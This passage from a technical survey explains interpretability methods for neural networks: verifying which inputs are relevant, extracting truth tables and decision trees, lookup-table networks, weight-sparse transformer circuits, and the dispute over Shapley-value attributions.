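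After a query search, the solver needs only one copy of the network. For each row of the truth table, it fixes the inputs in S and looks for a setting of the others that makes the network's output differ from the table's. If it proves that no such setting exists for any of the 2^k rows, the table matches the network on every example. If it finds one, a bisection between that example and one from the same row that matches the table finds a relevant input that the search missed.

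### Why the check is hard in the worst case

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that checking irrelevance is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. A counterexample is easy to verify, but no algorithm can rule one out in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. The problem is hard because a network can compute the AND of a logical formula and a new input z, and z is then irrelevant exactly when nothing satisfies the formula.

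More surprisingly, the problem is just as hard for a single unit. Suppose a unit returns 1 when

3·x1 + 5·x2 + 8·x3 + 13·x4 + z

is at least 17. Flipping z changes the output only if the other terms sum to exactly 16, which they do when x1 and x4 are 1. If the threshold is 15, they would have to sum to 14. No combination does, so z is irrelevant even though its weight isn't zero. In general, deciding whether z matters means deciding whether some of the weights sum to a given number, which is the subset-sum problem.

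Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. A unit with 100 inputs and 8-bit weights has at most about 25,000 possible sums, and a computer can list the reachable ones almost immediately. In networks with several layers, the difficulty comes from how units combine, so low-precision weights don't remove it.

Bassan and colleagues call a set of inputs S a global sufficient reason if the values of the inputs in S always determine the output. They prove that every function has a unique minimal set of this kind, which is the set of relevant inputs. To find it, one can start with all d inputs and try removing each in turn, leaving it out if the remaining set is still sufficient. The order doesn't affect the result, so d calls to a verification tool are enough.

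A single example, by contrast, can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons. Bassan and colleagues show that, for ReLU networks and under standard assumptions, finding the smallest of these is harder than finding the smallest global sufficient reason. They also consider how often two examples that agree on S have the same output, which is 1 minus the re-draw rate used in junta testing. Computing this share exactly is harder still, but a few thousand random pairs give a good estimate.

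### Compiling a network into a circuit

For some networks, a single long computation makes many later questions quick to answer. In a binarised network, every weight is +1 or −1 and every unit returns one of two values. Each unit therefore computes a Boolean function, which is 1 when enough of its inputs have the right value.

A binary decision diagram represents such a function as a flow chart that reads the inputs in a fixed order. It merges any two points from which the rest of the chart would be the same. For a binarised unit, the chart only has to record how many inputs have matched so far, so with 100 inputs it needs about 5,000 nodes at most. Combining the charts of all the units gives one for the whole network, but the chart can grow exponentially as they are combined.

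In a fully merged diagram, an input appears exactly when it is relevant. The running example needs four nodes: one for x7, one for x23, and two for x61, one of which outputs x61 and the other its opposite. Counting paths through the diagram also gives each input's exact influence. Adnan Darwiche's group at UCLA compiled small binarised networks into such diagrams and into a related, often more compact kind of circuit. In a 2020 study of handwritten digits in 16 × 16 pixel images, two networks with similarly high accuracy differed greatly in how many pixels one had to flip to change their answers.

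### What sizes are feasible

When a network has few inputs, the simplest way to prove that an input is irrelevant is to run the network on every combination of input values. At a million evaluations per second, this takes 72 minutes for 32 bits and 13 days for the 40 columns of the imaginary loan model. For 50 bits it would take 36 years, so one needs a solver instead.

The size of network a solver can handle depends heavily on the question. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units over large ranges of input values. By 2025, the tools in VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition, could handle image classifiers with millions of weights. But most problems about those classifiers concern tiny changes to one image, which leave most units' signs fixed. A relevance check covers every setting of the other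 inputs, which lets many more units change sign. Success on the image problems therefore doesn't imply that a solver can check relevance in networks of that size.

For an ordinary trained network, the solver will often return a counterexample, because leftover weights can make every input relevant. The investigator can then set the first-layer weights of all inputs outside S to zero. This guarantees, without a solver, that the edited network depends only on inputs in S, but the investigator still has to measure how often it disagrees with the original network on real examples.

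## When the truth table is too large

A truth table becomes too long for a person to understand well before it becomes hard to extract. A table over 10 inputs has 1,024 rows, and one over 20 inputs has 1,048,576. At a million evaluations per second, a computer fills in the larger table in about a second. A person reading one row per second would need about twelve days, and would probably still be unable to say what the function does.

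Most functions of 20 inputs have no short description in any notation, because there are 2^(2^20) of them and far fewer descriptions shorter than a million bits. A function has a short description only if it is regular in some way. The sums of interactions that SPEX fits to masked text are short descriptions, but each covers only a single text.

### Decision trees

A decision tree reads one input at its root, and the value determines which input it reads next. A tree of depth r reads at most r inputs on any one example, but different branches can read different inputs, so the whole tree can use up to 2^r − 1 inputs. A tree of depth 5 can therefore use 31 inputs. A truth table over 31 inputs has about two billion rows, while the tree has at most 32 leaves. The address function from the first section has 70 relevant inputs and would need a table with about 10^21 rows, but a tree of depth 7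 with 128 leaves computes it.

A decision tree needs as many leaves as the truth table has rows when the output can't be determined for any example without reading every input. For example, flipping any one input changes the parity of 20 inputs, so every path must read all 20 and the tree needs 2^20 leaves.

Extracting a tree from a network is harder than extracting a small junta. Boix-Adserà notes that the problem is NP-hard if an algorithm can only run the network and must handle any distribution of inputs. For uniform inputs, the best known query algorithm still takes more than polynomial time. His second algorithm therefore also uses the activations of the network's internal units.

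As before, let φ(x) be the vector of those activations, and let S be the list of conditions along a path that starts at the root, such as x7 = 1 and x23 = 0. The algorithm assumes that, for every such path, some weighted sum of the activations equals 1 when the example meets all the conditions and 0 otherwise:

w·φ(x) = AND_S(x) for all x, where w has length at most τ.

The smallest tree for the running example, (x7 AND x23) XOR x61, can start with x7. If x7 is 0, it reads x61 and returns it. If x7 is 1, it reads x23 and then x61. This tree has eleven nodes, so the assumption covers eleven ANDs, including an empty one at the root that is always true. The algorithm finds such ANDs and assembles them:

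1. Start with the empty AND.
2. Extend each AND on the current list by one more input, once as it is and once negated. With 100 inputs, this gives 200 ANDs in the first round.
3. Test each new AND with a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of the activations to the AND's values on random examples.
4. Discard the ANDs that the probes fit badly, and return to step 2 with the rest until the ANDs are as long as the tree is deep.
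5. Build the tree that best matches the network, using only paths on the list.

The probes have to fit longer ANDs more closely. An AND of i inputs equals 1 on 1/2^i of uniformly random examples, so a probe that always returns 0 has an average squared error of 1/2^i. An AND passes if its probe's error is below an eighth of 1/2^i and fails if the error is above a quarter of 1/2^i.

Few ANDs can pass. The reason is easiest to see with parities. Suppose w·φ equals a parity g with values +1 and −1. Since g² = 1, the average of g·(w·φ) is 1, so the vector of averages E[gφ] must have length at least 1/τ. Different parities are uncorrelated, so one unit's squared correlations with them sum to at most the unit's average squared activation. Summing over all units shows that at most τ²·E‖φ‖² parities can be weighted sums of the activations. ANDs overlap, so Boix-Adserà's bound for ANDs of i inputs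 is larger, at 2^(3i+4)·τ²·E‖φ‖², but it does not contain the number of inputs d. Each round therefore has at most 2d times that many candidates.

For step 5, the algorithm scores each AND by taking the share of examples that satisfy it and get output 1, then subtracting the share that satisfy it and get output 0. If the tree stops at that AND, the sign of the score gives the best label for the leaf. The absolute values of the leaves' scores sum to twice the tree's accuracy minus 1. In the running example, a leaf at x7 = 0 scores 0 because the output there is 1 half the time, but splitting it on x61 gives two leaves whose scores each have absolute value 1/4. Starting from the longest ANDs, the algorithm compares stopping with every possible split and stores the best subtree of each size. Guijarro and colleagues' method for truth tables uses the same kind of dynamic programming.

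The total time is polynomial in the size of the tree, the number of inputs and units, τ, the largest length of φ(x), and 2^r. For uniform inputs, the factor 2^r disappears because few examples reach the deep parts of a tree and the algorithm can cut those parts off.

The assumption about activations is strong, and the network in the first section that computes the running example with two hidden units violates it. Its units return a = x7 AND x23 and b = a AND x61, and no weighted sum of a and b closely approximates x7, x23 or x61 alone. None of the 200 ANDs would pass the first round, although the query search easily extracts this network's table.

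### How well the tree algorithm worked

Boix-Adserà's experiments, which the first section introduced, tested whether trained networks come close enough to the assumption. He trained networks on five random trees of each depth. In place of the error threshold, his program kept a fixed number of the best-fitting ANDs in each round, called the beam width. (The paper's results table labels this number k, which has nothing to do with the k of a k-junta.)

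| Tree depth | Beam width | Accuracy of the five extracted trees | Average number of probes | Share of all possible ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 87–100% | 4,090 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74–88% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 539,362 | 0.02% |

A full tree of depth 5 has 16 paths of length four, so a beam of 10 is too narrow to hold them all. With a beam of 1,000, four of the five trees were right on 100 per cent of inputs after rounding, and the fifth was right on 97 per cent. One wrong leaf out of 32 would make a tree wrong on about 3 per cent of inputs.

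An investigator could reduce the number of probes by running the query search first. In a tree of depth r, every relevant input has influence at least 1/2^(r−1). At depth 5, at least one random pair in 32 therefore reveals a relevant input not yet found, and finding all 31 takes at most about 1,000 pairs on average. Building ANDs from only those 31 inputs would reduce the number of possible ANDs from about 2.5 billion to 6 million.

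These experiments tested trees, whereas Boix-Adserà proved the result for juntas without testing it experimentally. The experiments don't show how much accuracy a small tree would lose on a network trained on photographs or customer records.

### Combining small tables by XOR

A function of many inputs may also split into parts that each depend on only a few. MACCHIATO, an algorithm by Ghoukasian and Kratsios, looks for such parts in labelled examples. It learns a sequence of tables, each on at most K inputs:

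1. Start with a predictor that always returns 0.
2. Mark the examples on which the current predictor is wrong.
3. Estimate each input's influence on the marks, and choose the K inputs with the most.
4. Build a table on those inputs that predicts the marks by majority vote, and shorten it with the logic minimiser Espresso.
5. XOR the table's output with the current prediction, and return to step 2.

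The XOR reverses the prediction wherever the new table predicts an error. With K = 6 and 20 rounds, the tables have at most 1,280 rows in total but can cover up to 120 inputs.

A second program compiles the tables into a ReLU network that gives the same output on every string of bits. The reader knows which units compute which part of the formula, though training the network further could break this correspondence.

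Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that, with high probability, the error on uniform examples is at most of order

√( m(2^S + S log(ed/S) + log(m/δ)) / T ),

where T is the number of examples, m the number of rounds and δ the allowed chance of failure in fitting the tables. The theorem assumes that the marks in every round depend on at most S inputs, with S no larger than K, that the algorithm estimates influences accurately enough to choose those inputs, and that each round uses fresh examples. These assumptions exclude the case for which one would want several tables. In the first round the predictor always returns 0, so the marks are the target function itself, which must then be an S-junta with a single small table. A more general version of the theorem allows other targets, but adds the error of the best table on the chosen inputs and does not bound how fast that error falls from round to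 round.

The experiments used random juntas, with a coin flip for each row of the truth table. Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared MACCHIATO with ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth and hidden widths. MACCHIATO was more accurate in four of eleven settings, three of which appear here:

| Inputs | Relevant inputs | K | Examples | MACCHIATO | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 84.8% | 100% |
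| 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 32,768 | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | all 1,048,576 | 91.8% | 100% |

The method did best when K equalled the number of relevant inputs, so one table was enough. When K was smaller, combining tables worked less well. In the last row of results, twenty tables with up to 1,280 rows in total were right on 91.8 per cent of examples, although one table with 256 rows would have been right on all of them. Random tables are a hard test because they have no parts to find. The method might do better on a target made of several small pieces.

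The second row is difficult partly because there is too little data to estimate influence. In 4,000 random strings of 23 bits, only about one pair differs in a given input alone. An investigator with a trained network could remove this obstacle by querying as many such pairs as needed. The final formula would still be hard to read as a whole, because any one of twenty tables can reverse the answer.

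### A table for every unit

Some networks are complicated as a whole but simple at each unit. If a unit receives X bits, one can run it on all 2^X combinations and replace it with a table. *LogicNets* (Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues, 2020) describes networks designed for this conversion. Each unit reads only a few randomly chosen units in the previous layer, and training restricts the signals between them to a few bits. A unit that reads six others at two bits each receives 12 bits, so its table has 4,096 rows. The paper allows at most 15 input bits per unit.

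The conversion itself loses no accuracy, because each table covers every combination of inputs the unit can receive. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) reports that an earlier method, NullaNet, filled in the tables of densely connected units from samples, which lost accuracy. In LogicNets, any loss comes from the restrictions on training. On a task that sorts particle jets into five types using 16 measurements, Umuroglu and colleagues' network was right 71.8 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a network that used 16-bit numbers. In detecting malicious network traffic, it scored 91.3 per cent, against 90.1 per cent for a dense network. The dense network was restricted to binary values, so this comparison doesn't show that sparse connections preserve accuracy.

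The jet network has about 500 units with 4,096 rows each, or about two million rows in total. A single table over all 16 measurements would have 2^48 rows, even at three bits per measurement. Two million is far fewer, but still too many to read, and the tables don't show what a unit's output stands for. Umuroglu and colleagues wanted speed rather than explanation, and their circuit classifies a jet in 13 billionths of a second.

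The individual tables are much simpler than they could be. In one of the traffic networks, an arbitrary table of the same size would take 682 of the chip's built-in six-input tables, but the learned ones took between 10 and 262 after the chip-design software simplified them. *Logic Shrinkage* (2021) found, in a related design, that each input added to a unit's table tends to contribute less than the ones before it, and that pruning usually removes these added inputs first.

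Later methods, described in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026), change what goes into a table. NeuraLUT puts a small sub-network into each table instead of a single unit, while differentiable weightless networks train the table entries and the connections directly. LogicNets can't convert an ordinary dense network because its units receive too many bits for a table.

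### One small table used many times

Adding two ten-digit binary numbers is a function of 20 bits, so its full table has over a million rows. Anyone who can add uses a much smaller table for one column and a carry, and applies it ten times.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract rules of this kind from recurrent networks, which read a list one element at a time and keep a vector of numbers, the hidden state, between steps. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that gets perfect test accuracy on the task. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state to simplify the weights, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

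Next, MIPS collects the hidden states from many examples and looks for clusters. For binary addition, 10,000 states formed four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits, the output digit and the carry. The network's update rule is then a small table that gives the new state for each combination of the current state and the next two digits. MIPS finds a short formula for the table and writes it as a Python program. If the carry is b and the next digits are c and d, the new digit is b XOR c XOR d, and the new carry is 1 when at least two of the three are 1.

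Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove that the resulting program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof applies only to the program, so the network could still behave differently on a list that leads to a hidden state outside the four clusters.

MIPS produced a program with 100 per cent accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures came from the extraction. In some, noise put a few wrong entries in the table and no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the more common of two digits, the network stored information in continuous quantities and had no finite set of states to tabulate. The method also tries every way of matching clusters to bit strings, and the number of ways rises from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10^13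 for four.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied a similar restriction to small language models. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then took 20 simple tasks and, for each one, looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. When sparse and dense models predicted equally well overall, the sparse models' circuits were about a sixteenth the size.

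One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects opening quotes of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end. The opening quote can be in many positions, so a table over positions would be huge, as it was for the address function. The circuit stays small because the same rule finds the quote in any position.

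Another circuit decides whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text and compares the result with a threshold. The average depends slightly on every position, so the circuit has no short truth table, but it can be described in a sentence. That description also predicts that the model will make mistakes when unmatched brackets in an earlier comment raise the average, or when a very long list dilutes it. Gao and colleagues found that both changes did cause mistakes, and that long lists also caused them in dense models of similar ability.

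The bracket circuit stores depth as the size of a number, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features cannot be reduced to on or off. Their circuits also depend on what replaces the deleted parts, much as a pixel's relevance depended on the colour that replaced it.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that most of each of these models is still unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how many single weights have a short description. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short Python function that picks out those places. To test a description, they restored the weight only where the function returned "true". The description passed if this undid at least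 75 per cent of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent. On new text, descriptions reliably passed for about 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. With the same amount of computation, a sparse model is therefore much less capable, and they don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones.

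They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal from double to single and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This result links one feature in the two models, but the dense model could still compute that feature through a different and much larger circuit.

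## What the relevant set says about feature relevance

An input either belongs to the relevant set S or doesn't, depending on the whole function. Someone who asks whether a feature matters may want to know something else, such as how often it matters, whether it affected a particular decision, or whether it is related to the real-world outcome. Knowing S doesn't fully answer any of these questions, but it makes some of them much easier to answer.

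### Relevance and the distribution of examples

In the running example, f(x) = (x7 AND x23) XOR x61, the relevant set is {7, 23, 61} whichever examples occur in practice, but influence depends on the examples. If x7 equals 1 in only 1 per cent of cases, flipping x23 changes the output in only 1 per cent of cases, so the influence of x23 falls from 1/2 to 0.01. The influences of x7 and x61 stay at 1/2 and 1. A user who rarely meets a case with x7 = 1 could reasonably ignore x23, although it is still in S.

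Relevance can also be defined from the data, without a trained model. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) starts from the best possible classifier for a distribution, which predicts the most likely label for each combination of feature values. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes this classifier less accurate. It is weakly relevant if removing it alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but adding it to some smaller set of features would increase accuracy.

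Their example has five bits, where x4 is always the opposite of x2 and x5 is always the opposite of x3. The label is x1 XOR x2. Nothing can replace x1, so it is strongly relevant. The bits x2 and x4 can replace each other, so both are weakly relevant. The other two, x3 and x5, are irrelevant. Under an older definition, a feature is relevant only if its value alone changes the probability of the label, so none of the five would be relevant.

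As with copied columns, the data don't determine whether a trained network uses x2, x4 or both. It could even use x3 and x5. The function x1 XOR x2 XOR (x3 AND x5) gives the right label every time, because x3 and x5 are never both 1 in the data.

If every combination of values can occur and f determines the label, the strongly relevant features are exactly the members of S. A feature outside S can still be weakly relevant if it tends to have the same value as a member of S and can partly substitute for it. If the features are also independent, none are weakly relevant. In their 1997 review, Blum and Langley similarly distinguished relevance to the target function, where flipping an input can change the label, from relevance to a sample or a distribution.

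The relevant set of a trained model can lack a feature that the task depends on, because the model may do better without it. Kohavi and John take the target (x1 AND x2) OR x3 and allow the model to be only a single AND of features. The best such model uses x3 alone and is right 87.5 per cent of the time, and adding either of the other features makes it worse. The relevant set can also contain features that the task doesn't need. On a benchmark with three irrelevant features, the tree-learning program C4.5 built a tree with 15 internal nodes, five of which tested irrelevant features. Removing the irrelevant features reduced its error from 24.3 to 11.1 per cent.

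### Shapley values on the running example

A Shapley value measures how much an input contributes to the output on one example, whereas influence is an average over all examples. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the inputs, and a value function v(A) assigns a worth to each set A of inputs. This is usually the model's average output when the inputs in A keep their values from the example and the others take random values. If we fix the inputs one at a time, each one changes this average, and an input's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. SHAP, a very widely used explanation tool, estimates these values.

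Take the example with x7 = x23 = x61 = 1, where the output is 0, and let the fill-in values be uniformly random. With nothing fixed, the average output is 1/2. It is 3/4 when only x61 is fixed, 1/2 for every other set of one or two relevant inputs, and 0 when all three are fixed. The moves are:

| Order of fixing | x7 | x23 | x61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 23, 61 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 23, 7, 61 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
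| 7, 61, 23 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 23, 61, 7 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 61, 7, 23 | −1/4 | −1/2 | +1/4 |
| 61, 23, 7 | −1/2 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| Average | −5/24 | −5/24 | −1/12 |

The three Shapley values add up to −1/2, which is this output minus the average output. Fixing any of the other 97 inputs doesn't change the average, so their Shapley values are 0.

Although x61 has twice the influence of x7 or x23, its Shapley value here is the smallest. Fixing x61 first raises the average output, because the output is 1 in three of the four rows with x61 = 1. Fixing it last lowers the average. The Shapley value adds these changes together, so they partly cancel. Influence avoids this cancellation because it counts how often flipping an input changes the output in either direction.

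The Fourier expansion gives the same result more directly. With the output written as 0 or 1 instead of a sign, it is

f = 1/2 − ¼·y61 − ¼·y7·y61 − ¼·y23·y61 + ¼·y7·y23·y61.

Uniform fill-in divides each term's value on the example equally among the inputs in that term. The four terms after the constant equal +1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/4, so the total share of x61 is 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/8 − 1/12 = −1/12. To compute influence, we instead square the coefficients of the sign version of f, so no term is negative, and count each squared coefficient in full for every input in its term.

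On other examples, x61 has a Shapley value much larger in magnitude than the other two inputs. When all three inputs are 0, its value is −5/12, compared with −1/24 for each of the others. The mean absolute Shapley value over all eight rows is 7/24 for x61 and 1/8 for each of the others, which gives the same ranking as influence.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that a feature that never changes the model's output has a Shapley value of zero on every example, provided the fill-in breaks the correlations between features. With uniform fill-in, the converse also holds. An input in S appears in at least one Fourier term, so its Shapley value is a sum of different sign products, which can't be zero on every example. S therefore consists of exactly those inputs whose Shapley value is non-zero on at least one example.

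This makes exact calculation practical for a small junta. With 100 inputs, the definition requires averaging over 2^99 sets for each one, but once we know S we need only four sets for each of the three relevant inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe how to calculate the values exactly from a truth table, rather than estimate them, in time polynomial in the table's size. In their tests on six small datasets, the SHAP tool's estimates put the features in the same order as the exact values in only 113 of 3,200 cases.

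### Fixing the output on a single example

A sufficient reason, a set of inputs whose values fix the output, also concerns one example, but it involves no averages. These are the minimal sufficient reasons in the running example, from which we can't remove any input:

| x7 | x23 | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | {7, 61} and {23, 61} |
| 0 | 1 | {7, 61} |
| 1 | 0 | {23, 61} |
| 1 | 1 | {7, 23, 61} |

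Only a quarter of examples need all three inputs.

S is the union of the minimal sufficient reasons of all examples. If an input is in S, flipping it changes the output on some example, so every sufficient reason for that example must include it. Conversely, suppose a minimal sufficient reason for some example includes input i. Without i, the reason's other values no longer fix the output, so flipping i changes the output for some setting of the other inputs, and i is in S.

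We can also look for a set of inputs that fixes the output with high probability. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) calls a set δ-relevant for an example if fixing its values and randomising the rest preserves the output with probability at least δ. When x7 = 0, x23 = 1 and x61 = 0, the output is 0, and fixing x61 alone preserves that output with probability 3/4.

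Adding an input to a δ-relevant set can make the output less likely to stay the same. When all three inputs are 1, a random example has the same output half the time, but a random example with only x61 fixed at 1 has the same output a quarter of the time. We therefore can't find the smallest δ-relevant set by starting with every input and dropping one at a time until no more can be dropped, as we can for the relevant set.

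Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete, which makes it harder than NP-complete problems under standard assumptions. There are many candidate sets, and checking each one requires counting over all settings of the remaining inputs. Random sampling can replace the exact count if the threshold at δ need not be sharp, but the search over sets remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0. Returning all d inputs already guarantees a factor of d, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than returning every input.

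These problems are easier for decision trees, for which the δ-relevant problem is in NP, according to *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021). Deciding whether a given input appears in any minimal sufficient reason for an example takes polynomial time for a tree. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) places the same question for neural networks in Σ₂ᵖ, which is probably much larger than NP.

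Extracting a small truth table removes these obstacles. Fixing an input outside S never changes the probabilities, so the search only needs to cover subsets of S. For k = 8 there are 256 subsets and 256 rows, and a laptop can check every combination in well under a second.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva used sufficient reasons to argue that Shapley values are misleading. They call a feature relevant to an example if it appears in at least one of that example's minimal sufficient reasons. This is narrower than membership in S, and the difference explains some of the disagreement with Shapley values.

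Their simplest case is an address function with one address bit. The output equals x2 when x1 = 1 and x3 when x1 = 0. For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, the output is 0, and x1 and x2 alone determine it. No minimal sufficient reason contains x3, yet its Shapley value is 1/8, because x3 = 1 makes an output of 1 more likely while x1 is random.

On the example 1, 1, 1, {1, 2} is a minimal sufficient reason, but the Shapley value of x1 is 0. Fixing x1 raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 when only x2 is already fixed, and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 when only x3 is already fixed. These two changes have equal weight, so they cancel, and in the remaining orders fixing x1 doesn't change the average.

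*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a less abstract example, a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a college student has. It always predicts one for an honours student. For anyone else it predicts zero, four or seven, depending on household and field of study. Consider an honours student from an urban household who studies science. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) work out the scores in full in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, and get 0 for honours status, 0.08 for household and −0.5 for field of study. But changing honours status would change the prediction from one to zero, and changing the other two features would have no effect.

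*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist among Boolean functions with any number of variables. In these cases, Shapley values rank a feature that is in no minimal sufficient reason above a feature that is in at least one. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous models with the same problem.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a feature can have the largest Shapley score even if it has no role in any explanation or in any minimal change that would alter the output. The paper therefore rejects the reply that Shapley values and sufficient reasons needn't agree because they measure different things.

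The reply is right about the mathematics. The 1/8 for x3 correctly measures how x3 moves the average while x1 is unknown. In all the cases above, the features with unwanted scores are also in S, so the model does use them on other examples. But the critics have a good point about how people read the scores. Early papers said that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would score 0. That is true if "no influence" means that the feature never changes any output, but not if it means that the feature can't change the output being explained. A doctor or a loan applicant reading an explanation of a single decision will probably assume the second meaning.

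The critics later traced the problem to the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that Shapley's way of dividing credit is sound and that the trouble comes from applying it to average outputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) therefore sets v(A) to 1 if A is a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. A feature's corrected score is then zero exactly when no minimal sufficient reason contains it. Here are both scores on the running example:

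| x7, x23, x61 | Value function | Score of x7 | Score of x23 | Score of x61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Average output | −5/24 | −5/24 | −1/12 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Sufficiency | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | Average output | −5/24 | 1/24 | −1/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | Sufficiency | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Average output | −1/24 | −1/24 | −5/12 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Sufficiency | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The corrected scores behave as an explanation of a single output should, but they discard information. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The scoring also gives a set of inputs that fixes the output 99.9 per cent of the time no more value than the empty set.

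They are also hard to compute for large models. The tool nuSHAP approximates them, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only against a sample of the model's outputs. A set passes if no sampled example matches its values but has a different output. This is a weak test when there are many inputs. With 1,000 random samples of 100 bits, any 14 inputs would pass about 94 per cent of the time, because no sample matches all 14 values.

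Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was about 0 for the digits but 0.84 for a decision tree on a dataset of iris flowers, so their finding of "essentially no correlation" is true of the digits but not of every dataset. The comparison shows that the choice of value function often changes the ranking in practice, but it can't show which ranking is better.

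Huang and Marques-Silva suggest another ranking, which counts the minimal sufficient reasons that contain each feature and gives more weight to small ones. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) argues for a measure of this kind because many features can be relevant to the same example. It also proves that this counting is #P-complete even for decision trees, so a fast method for large trees is unlikely. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests another family of scores, derived from Shapley's. All these scores are easy to compute from a table with 256 rows.

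### How little a score reveals about nearby behaviour

People often use attribution scores to predict how a model's output would change if a feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of scores can't support such predictions. The class includes SHAP and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the example.

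The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose a model f has a single feature. By completeness, the feature's score is f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, let x = 0.1, and let f be 0 everywhere within 0.2 of x. Small changes to x then have no effect on f, but we can choose f's values further away to give its average, and so the score, any value. We can also take a function that rises steeply near 0.1 and change it elsewhere until its score is 0. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

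Someone who sees only the score therefore can't do better than guess whether the model is sensitive to the feature, or in which direction. More precisely, if a rule uses only the score, its worst-case detection rate for sensitive models is at most its worst-case false alarm rate.

The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous, or at least takes more than a few values, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that bend sharply away from the example, as ReLU networks can, and that the rule has to work for every possible model. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose scores are reliable, or to single bits, which have no values outside the neighbourhood. *Explainability is Not a Game* shows that a similar failure can happen with a yes-or-no feature: honours status scored 0 even though changing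 it would change the prediction.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks. They trained ten on each of eight datasets, moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted it about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than chance on images.

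*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result: single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. To solve this, it proposes scoring groups of features together.

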